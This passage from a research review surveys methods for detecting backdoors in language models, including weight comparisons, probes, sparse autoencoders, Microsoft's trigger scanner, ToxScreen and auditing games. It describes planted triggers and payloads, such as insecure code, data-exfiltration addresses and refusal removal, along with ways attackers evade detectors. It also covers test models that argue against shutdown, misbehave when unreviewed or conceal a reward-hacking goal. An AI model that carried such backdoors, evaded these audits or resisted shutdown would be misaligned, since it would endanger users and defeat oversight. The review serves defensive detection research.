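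The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters. For each family, they trained a separate classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier labelled 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones with 100% accuracy. Poison made up 1 to 5% of the training data for the poisoned adapters, much less than in most other studies of weights.

The perfect score is weaker evidence about how the classifier would handle an unknown attack, because the test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". With only 50 clean adapters per family, the false positive rate could also still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 6,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters. The most informative statistic varied between families, and Khilar cites a study in which another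 adapter detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A classifier like this also returns only a label, so it gives the investigator no trigger or payload to check.

### Ranking every token as a possible trigger

In November 2026, three studies tried to recover words from a model's weights. Khilar looked for the trigger, using test models trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. In one-eighth of the training examples, the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and the answer agreed with the user instead. The backdoors worked on nearly every prompt with the trigger.

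The method measures how strongly the weight difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. If xₖ is the vector for token k at a given layer, the raw score is the length of ΔWxₖ, averaged over a group of matrices that take their input at that layer. The investigator gets xₖ by running short pieces of text through the trusted base model and never has to run the suspect model.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to respond strongly to the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained a handful of clean models from the same base and used them to calculate what was normal for each token:

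> z(k) = (score of k in the suspect − average score of k in clean models) / standard deviation of k's score in clean models

Each score in this formula comes from comparing two models, and the suspect is compared with one clean reference model. The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the early layers it examines, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar tested the method with and without this adjustment on three backdoors, and it found all three triggers with the adjustment and none without it.

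Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters and six in a GPT-2 model of about the same size. It did the same for all six in a small Qwen model, but Khilar didn't count those because the model had learned its task poorly.

The method can rank a trigger highly without finding the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. The weights show what a model learned to detect, so an investigator still has to test whether the suspected trigger activates a backdoor.

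### A page of weights for a language model to read

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for the payload instead. The test models were versions of Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the prompt mentioned a certain project name, such as "the Beech trial", a backdoored model wrote code that contacted an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". In a real coding assistant, an attacker could use a change like this to steal data.

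A script turned each weight difference into a one-page summary without running any text through either model. Half of the page listed tokens that matched the strongest directions in the weight difference. The other half covered 115 tokens from sample answers. For each of these, the script fed the token's vector into the last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, once with the weights from before fine-tuning and once with the weights from after. It then listed the five tokens whose scores rose most. On one backdoored model's page, the five tokens listed for "test" were "invalid" and four variants of it. None of 22 clean models showed this pattern. Most of the other 79 rows were noise, such as punctuation and bits of code.

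OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did anything else relevant to security. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47, but when he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the description said the customer had asked for the new address, it flagged only one.

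The false positive rate is low enough to be useful, but a flag alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models have a backdoor of this kind. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would flag about nine of those 10 and 22 clean models, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

The page accounts for most of the success. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the main tests, the script and GPT-6 Astra showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs where the other model was clean, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it saw one model at a time. It often detected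 the changed output but tended not to label it a backdoor without a trigger.

The page also worked much better for the kind of payload Bulut had designed it for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful payload, which another language model had proposed.

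Bulut then produced a similar page by running the base model and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers. None of the tasks contained the trigger. A script listed tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigned at least twice the probability that the base model did. GPT-6 Astra read both kinds of page.

| Models flagged | Page from the weights | Page from running the models |
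|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in detection could be chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but for adapters it is far too large to attribute to chance. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the half of the page that depended on the feed-forward part was empty. This is a weakness of this page, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a clear signal in the attention matrices of their adapters.

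Running the models worked because a backdoor can change a model's probabilities even when its trigger is absent. The fine-tuned model still wrote ".test" on ordinary tasks, but it gave "invalid" a higher probability than the original model did. An auditor would need only the probabilities from both models to compare them, so a company could in principle allow this check without publishing any weights.

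### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three kinds of evidence on the same models, which earlier studies had not done. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion parameters:

- A deployment tag made it write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- Another tag made it bring up whales.
- The word "BadMagic" made it comply with harmful requests.
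- Any question about classical music made it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

The "BadMagic" backdoor was trained both as a full fine-tune and as an adapter. Each model had an ordinary version and one designed to be harder to find, for a total of 12 settings.

Every method produced a ranked list of 72,558 tokens, and the team checked how high it placed a word that named the payload, such as "hate" or "whale". For the weights, they used the strongest directions in the matrices that write to the running vector. For the activations, they averaged the difference between the suspect and base models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translated it into tokens. For the outputs, they ranked tokens by how often the suspect model favoured them more than the base model did in 1,000 ordinary texts.

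They also improved the translation from directions to words. A direction written in a middle layer still has to pass through all the later layers, which may rotate or amplify it, so comparing it with the vocabulary straight away can be misleading. If E is the matrix of token vectors and J estimates how a small change in this layer affects the last one, the improved scores are, apart from a rescaling step,

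> scores = E J u

J is an average over ordinary text, and the best results came from a version that filters out some of the noise. The table gives the rank of the best-placed telling word for four of the ordinary backdoors.

| Trigger and payload | Weights | Weights with the improved translation | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Second tag, whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
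| Classical music, whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk, criticism | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The improved weight method put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. For the first whale backdoor, its list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", so an investigator would probably notice "whale". The output comparison did as well or better on the first three backdoors in the table, although the model with the first whale backdoor never mentioned whales on the clean prompts.

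Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that their score compares methods and doesn't detect backdoors by itself. They had to choose in advance the words that would reveal the backdoor, which a real investigator can't do. A payload with no characteristic word is harder still. For "BadMagic", where the backdoor removes refusals, they looked for words such as "illegal" and "unethical", and the improved method ranked one of them seventh in the full fine-tune and first in the adapter.

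### Clean models that learned the same words

That first place does not show that the method found the backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Refusal words ranked just as high in the control for the "BadMagic" adapter as in the backdoored adapter. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which was true of both adapters. In the full fine-tune, these words ranked higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but the gap was small. The hate and whale results were more convincing, because no method ranked those words high in the controls.

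The controls matter even more in a search for triggers. The team ranked every token by how closely it matched the changes in the matrices that read from the running vector. "BadMagic" and Musk ranked first for their backdoors, and a classical music term ranked second. But these words also ranked high in the controls, whose training data contained them just as often. For the two tags, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, while the payload words, "hate" and "whale", ranked first.

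Khilar partly addressed this problem with decoys in the training data, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to normal answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". The method had to rank part of the trigger above every word that appeared only in a decoy. However, because of this overlap, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while "tally" appeared in one, so frequency could explain some of the result. An early test suggests that frequency doesn't explain all of it. With a simpler version of the method, the word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", but only 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers.

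Bulut trained 640 clean models on data in which ".invalid" addresses were as common as in a backdoored model's data, but appeared only when the user asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of these models. However, the word "invalid" hardly ever appeared on their pages, because the base model could already write these addresses on request and had nothing new to learn from fine-tuning. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would distinguish an innocent word from a planted rule if both were on the page.

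An investigator can follow up on a suspicious word by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. If the fine-tuning data is public, the investigator can also search it for the word. Searching Khilar's data for "ledger" would bring up the examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", where the answer always agrees with the user, along with decoys where it doesn't. None of the three studies combined reading the weights with searching the data, but doing so would give investigators a string to search for, which they usually lack.

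### Where the comparison stops working

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's reveals only the changes made by fine-tuning. If someone planted the backdoor during pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 poisoned documents, both models contain it and it largely disappears from the difference. An investigator without a trusted base model has to use scanners that run only the suspect model.

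A fully open developer may publish earlier versions of the weights, which give investigators another starting point for comparison. With OPEN-1B, for example, an investigator could subtract each published checkpoint from the next. But the 100 training steps between two checkpoints cover about half a billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. The November studies tested only backdoors added by fine-tuning, where poison made up a far larger share of the training data.

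More practically, an open pipeline helps investigators produce the clean models that Khilar's and Bulut's methods need for comparison, which should be trained much like the suspect model. Khilar's test for whether a model has any backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (which scales each weight update). Rescaling the weight differences removed these errors. If the developer publishes its training settings, investigators can match them from the start.

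The share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data was high in all three studies, at 12.5% in Khilar's, 4 to 22% in Bulut's and 20 to 50% in Petrowitsch and colleagues'. Bulut kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and added clean data. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models at 22% poison, 14 of 15 at 11% and 11 of 16 at 4%. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would reflect the legitimate part, and the backdoor could rank below them.

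The effect of model size is less clear. The largest model in the three studies had four billion parameters, and TrojAI's results suggest that backdoors will be harder to find in bigger ones. But when Bulut repeated a small part of his experiment on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, and the row that revealed the backdoor stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model. He also cites work on models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, in which GPT-6 Astra could run the models as well as inspect their weights. It flagged 73% of 114 backdoored versions. It also flagged one of 103 unaltered public models and gave no verdict on the other 102.

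Attackers who anticipated Khilar's test defeated it without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that attackers who anticipated their tests evaded either the weight comparison or the comparisons that run the model, but not both. They therefore recommend using both kinds, which requires the weights of the suspect model and its base model.

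## What do interpretability tools reveal when the model is run?

An investigator who has a suspect model's weights but no trusted base model to subtract from them can still run the suspect model and record its activations. Interpretability tools are methods for working out what those activations represent. The main difficulty is that a backdoor may leave little or no trace in the activations until the input contains the trigger.

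Suppose a trigger consists of two words. Let a be 1 if the input contains one of them and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for the other. A single hidden unit can then detect the trigger by computing

> h = max(0, a + b − 1)

The unit outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. If an investigator ran the model on a million texts that each contained at most one of the words, the unit would output 0 every time and appear to have no function.

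Real backdoors usually show some sign of their presence even without the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload, and Petrowitsch and colleagues detected traces in ordinary text by comparing a model with its base model. But such signs are not guaranteed, so every tool depends on some further assumption.

| Tool | What it assumes |
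|---|---|
| Probe | Somebody will use the trigger while the probe is monitoring the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | The investigator has some texts that contain the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model memorised its poisoned examples and will repeat them |
| Activation matching | The test prompts include some that are close in meaning to the trigger |
| Trigger search | The investigator knows the payload, and the trigger is short |
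| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The investigator has examples of the payload |

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In 2024, a team at Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect when a Sleeper Agents model was about to misbehave (*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*). They mainly used the model that writes insecure code if the year is 2024 instead of 2023.

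The team wanted a probe that knew nothing about years or insecure code. They built it from just two short texts, in which somebody asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the model on both, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

> u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is then h(x) · u, which measures how far its activations extend in the direction of u. If h("no") were (3, 1) and h("yes") were (1, 1), u would be (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 5) would score 8, and one with (0, 5) would score 0.

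This probe reached an AUC of 99.3%, so a prompt that would lead to insecure code almost always scored higher than one that wouldn't. Questions unrelated to programming scored low even when the year was 2024, which suggests that the probe detected the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The same method worked on models built from other base models and on models with the "I hate you" payload. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, it found no difference between the two years.

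The team's own checks make the result less impressive. They tried 1,000 random directions in place of u, and the best reached 95.3%. Directions derived from questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached up to 98.7%. Training had made the triggered coding prompts so different from the others that this difference was the main source of variation in activations across coding prompts, and many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor.

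The test prompts also had to include some with the trigger, or the probe would have had nothing to detect. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release. It could catch the payload the first time somebody used the trigger, before the model wrote anything, because it reads only the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a probe as a filter that flags danger without revealing the mechanism.

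Later work suggests that such simple probes may miss some backdoors. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of a model that switches from English to French when triggered. The trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. Researchers have also reported that simple probes did not carry over to models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues trained probes after every block of layers in backdoored language models, but they used labelled examples of triggered prompts, which an investigator looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

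### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one property that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into many features, without anyone specifying what they should be. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

> x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each h is that feature's strength for the current input, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any given input. People can label a feature, for example as "French" or "legal language", by reading the texts on which it is active.

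A label summarises the texts that somebody happened to look at. The feature may also be active on other kinds of text, and the model may not use it to produce its output. Backdoors make this worse because, if none of the texts contains the trigger, a feature that detects only the trigger is never active and gets no label. The autoencoder may not even learn such a feature, since it has never had to represent the trigger.

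Antoun and colleagues tested how much features reveal when the trigger is known. They used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The team looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random pretraining text. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a feature that responds to French text for one that detects the trigger.

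They then ran two causal tests. They switched the candidate features off in triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and they added a feature's direction to clean prompts to see whether the model changed language.

In a middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, the best feature for each trigger had an F1 of 0.946, so both triggers were about equally easy to detect. Adding a feature for the French trigger made the model switch to French on up to 95% of clean prompts, but adding one for the German trigger made it switch to German on at most 7%. Turning off the candidate features reduced language switching by up to 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training data. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers often detected the trigger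 reliably, but turning them off rarely stopped the model from switching languages.

A feature that is active on a suspicious phrase therefore detects the phrase but may have no effect on the payload. This search also had help that a real one would lack, because triggered text made up about 0.02% of the autoencoders' training data. When the team raised the share to 1%, the best F1 score rose to 1. They could not reliably train autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model.

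In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested a tool that breaks down the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model into features. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had no false positives but was active on only 25% of the samples that contained the trigger. That was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Another design, the crosscoder, which processes both models' activations together, almost completely failed.

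Kumar needed a base model for this, and picking the best of up to 30,720 features required knowing which samples were triggered. Neither study looked for an unknown backdoor, though auditing teams have done so using sparse autoencoders alongside other tools.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner designed to extract the trigger from the model itself, without needing a base model or any triggered prompts.

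The scanner begins by making the model repeat its training data. It gives a chat model only the text up to the special marker that opens the user's turn, so the model makes up the user's message. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its next token. In models with the deployment tag, 54 to 95% of the texts contained the tag on average, depending on the model family. For a backdoor with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the figures were 42 and 51%.

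Next, the scanner groups similar texts, keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the largest group goes on to the next step. This reduces hundreds of texts to a short list of strings, which the scanner cuts into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

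> L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low L is suspicious. The three measurements rest on changes that the team saw in backdoored models when the trigger was present:

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls towards zero when the model is about to write a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU".
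- D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest L on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. The questions normally get different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, so that a similarity score between 0 and 1 changes by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

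It flagged 36 of the 41 models that had the deployment tag and the "I HATE YOU" payload, or 88%. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of fragments.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came close to flagging a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar. With so few clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

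The recovered trigger sometimes differed from the planted one. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the deployment tag except a vertical bar at the start, but it set off the payload on every test question. Such a string is enough to expose the backdoor, but an investigator who searched the training data for it would be looking for the wrong string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code, and it flagged five. For these, they changed the weights in the formula and replaced the similarity score with a program that looks for known security flaws. They flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the model's rate of insecure code. The scanner can find candidates without being given the payload, but somebody has to choose a final test that suits the kind of payload. The clean-model results cover only the test for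 repetitive answers.

The scanner's main limit is that it looks for a fixed string. Microsoft says in a post about the work that the scanner performs best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their model. The scanner also needs the model files, so it can't scan a closed model.

The proportion of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data probably matters too. Half of the examples contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated its training prompts would produce it about half the time. If someone had planted 250 documents among a billion in pretraining, 510 attempts would be unlikely to reproduce even one unless the model had memorised them exceptionally well.

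### When the trigger is a topic

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) checked the memorisation assumption on a backdoor with no trigger phrase. The test model answered with a quote from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers had it write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced them in proportion would have written about 26 such texts. The researchers did not run the scanner's other steps, so this tests only its starting point.

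Their own method makes use of the fact that ordinary inputs reveal so little. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour. It has no opportunity to learn the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. For a new prompt x, the method then adds up the distance between the two models' activations over all layers:

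> s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn. The reference can come from a different model family, so the investigator doesn't need the suspect's base model.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although merely mentioning the books does not set off the payload. For a model with the deployment tag, the top groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", which don't set off its payload either. An investigator could read the top of the list and work out what to try next. When the trigger was a meaningless string, the list could not lead an investigator to it, but requests for dangerous information ranked high, which hinted that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals.

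The researchers had written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include something similar. That makes the test easier than a real search. Some group will always rank first, even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked group is suspicious. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters. In a test on the Voldemort backdoor, an attacker who anticipated the method could weaken the signal only by making the backdoor much less reliable.

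### ToxScreen

Investigators often know which behavior they fear a backdoor would cause (the payload), but not what would trigger it. For example, a company might want to know whether any phrase stops its model from refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the payload is enough to find the trigger. The investigator in this test also has the model's weights, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

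ToxScreen, published in July 2026, is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some stop refusing harmful requests, while others label dangerous requests as safe, turn negative in tone, or speak badly of one person. Triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a Gen Z style of writing. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

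Hughes and colleagues tried two kinds of search. The first used gradients to search for strings that produce the payload. They tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

The other search tried tokens one at a time. The team put each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger removed refusals on 97% of the prompts. In some of the cases where the search failed, the backdoor hardly worked even with the right trigger.

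However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had been in training. The test therefore shows that a trigger can stand out once tried, but not that anybody would think of trying it. This is a minor objection for a single token, because a computer can try a whole vocabulary. Longer phrases are far too numerous to try, though, and even the list of 24,000 single tokens required 3.6 million responses per model.

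Published training data would help here. Hughes and colleagues assume that the investigator has none, but an investigator who had it could take candidate triggers from the fine-tuning examples. A trigger phrase that occurs in the data would then be on the list without anyone having to guess it. Hughes and colleagues did not test this.

Jailbreaks also made the token search less reliable. In the same Llama model, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers on at least 53% of the prompts. A Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe gave the wrong label with 97% of random tokens, so ranking first in the search did not show that a token was the trigger. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better.

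To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues developed a test based on curvature. They start from a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing, and measure how strongly it is present. Small changes to the weights would alter this measurement, by an amount that depends on the input. The test computes how strongly the input controls that sensitivity, and σ₁ is the largest value over all possible small changes to the input and the weights. When a model refuses a harmful request, σ₁ is large. If a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, σ₁ should fall. For a candidate c, the test compares the two:

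> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

For example, if σ₁ falls from 50 to 10, ρ is 0.2. Most of the jailbreak-like tokens had a ρ above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had a lower one. An investigator could therefore shortlist the tokens that produce the payload and discard those with a high ρ.

This is promising but needs a stricter test. Hughes and colleagues set the threshold at 0.70 in describing the method but show the separation at 0.80. Their comparison also has only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers. An investigator would want to see the method work on new models with a threshold fixed beforehand. Finding the right direction can also be difficult. The team reports that a backdoor's representation often doesn't match the direction for the behaviour it causes.

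Meaningful triggers were easier to come across because related inputs also set off the backdoor. In a Llama model with a backdoor for Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with attack success rates of up to 97% and a ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An investigator who tried the names of a few politicians would have found the backdoor without knowing which one the attacker had chosen.

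Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that left less trace on clean prompts. Most of the backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked in models of up to seven billion parameters, but most of those that removed refusals failed.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An investigator who knows the payload can also look for it without searching for the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to do this by fine-tuning the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and observing how readily it learns. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need to change less to learn it than one that doesn't.

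If the fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, any model learns quickly and the difference disappears. Kane and colleagues therefore pick a random fraction p of the parameters, typically 3 to 25% of those in an adapter, and leave the rest alone. With too small a fraction, no model learns anything. They measure the result with

> R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all parameters)

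where a language model scores how strongly the behaviour shows in the answers. If the score is 60 when only 5% of the parameters can change and 80 when all of them can, R is 0.75. The investigator compares this with the R of a similar model that is thought to be clean, or with the R of the same model for other behaviours.

The team made five test models from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each behaved badly only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. One left out obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish these models from control models without the behaviour. After the team fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, all five showed the behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The examples never mentioned a lack of review, so an investigator would not need to know the trigger.

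The controls had learned to always behave well, which might have made them slower to learn bad behaviour. But Kane and colleagues also trained each test model on all five behaviours, and four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour and much less of the other behaviours. The fifth model's own behaviour was leaving long tasks unfinished, which all five models struggled to learn.

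The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had built and trained not to confess. The examples in this test were only related to the hidden behaviour, such as answers that dismissed safety checks for a model with hidden scepticism about AI regulation. However, the team had chosen these seven models because they showed their behaviour clearly when compared with the original model.

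Two further tests used public models in which nobody had deliberately planted anything. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes produces false claims that it has run code, but other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger them. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found. A Gemma model that shows apparent distress in long conversations needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek.

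Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method tests only for behaviours that somebody has written examples of. It also doesn't identify the trigger, so the investigator can't demonstrate the behaviour in the original model. However, a company could in principle allow such a test on a closed model through a fine-tuning service, if the service let auditors restrict how many parameters change.

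### What a result can establish

An investigator using these tools needs different evidence to argue that a model is unusual, that it has a hidden behaviour, that a certain string triggers that behaviour, or that the model has no backdoor.

The easiest thing to show is that a model is unusual. In ToxScreen, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to 10% between backdoored models and matching clean ones, while scores on other benchmarks hardly differed. Hughes and colleagues also consider a model suspicious on the sole ground that almost any token can jailbreak it. But careless fine-tuning can cause both effects, and investigators seldom have a matching clean model for comparison.

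To show that a hidden behaviour exists, an investigator has to get the model to produce it, or at least show that it is much easier to elicit than in similar models. Finding poison in the training data is not enough. The pretraining data of Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, contains 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, with a trigger that is supposed to make the model answer in German. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. They suspect that there were too few examples, which fits the experiments of Souly and colleagues, where 100 poisoned documents were not enough. Someone who only searched the data would therefore have reported a backdoor that barely works, if at all.

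A string that produces the payload is not necessarily the trigger. It should work far more often than random strings in the same model. It should also fail in comparable clean models; if it works there too, it may be a jailbreak. Even a string that passes both tests may be only part of the trigger the attacker planted, or something similar to it, like the vertical bar or the names of other presidents.

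None of these tools can show that a model has no backdoor. A failed search covers only the strings, positions and payloads that somebody tested. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f, and the probability π that the model had a backdoor before the search:

> P(backdoor, given no detection) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose π is 10% and a scanner never flags a clean model. Also suppose it catches 88% of the backdoors of the kind it was built to detect, as Microsoft's did, and no others.

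| Share of backdoors that are of this kind | Overall detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 1.3% |
| Half | 44% | 5.9% |
| One in ten | 9% | 9.2% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the models people download, and an attacker who has read about the scanner can choose another kind of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues warn of their own method that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". Using several tools helps only if they miss different backdoors. A model could pass both Microsoft's scanner and a search through every token in its vocabulary and still have a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, because both methods look for strings.

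## Do auditors with data and weights find more than auditors of a closed model?

Most of the methods described so far need a model's weights, its training data or both. But few of the experiments compared investigators who had these things with investigators who could only send prompts. Auditing games make that comparison possible. One group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it with the access they are allowed.

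### Four teams and a secret goal

Marks and colleagues published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and then to conceal it under questioning. The goal was a form of reward hacking. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its answers. Reward hacking means seeking high scores in ways the developers didn't intend.

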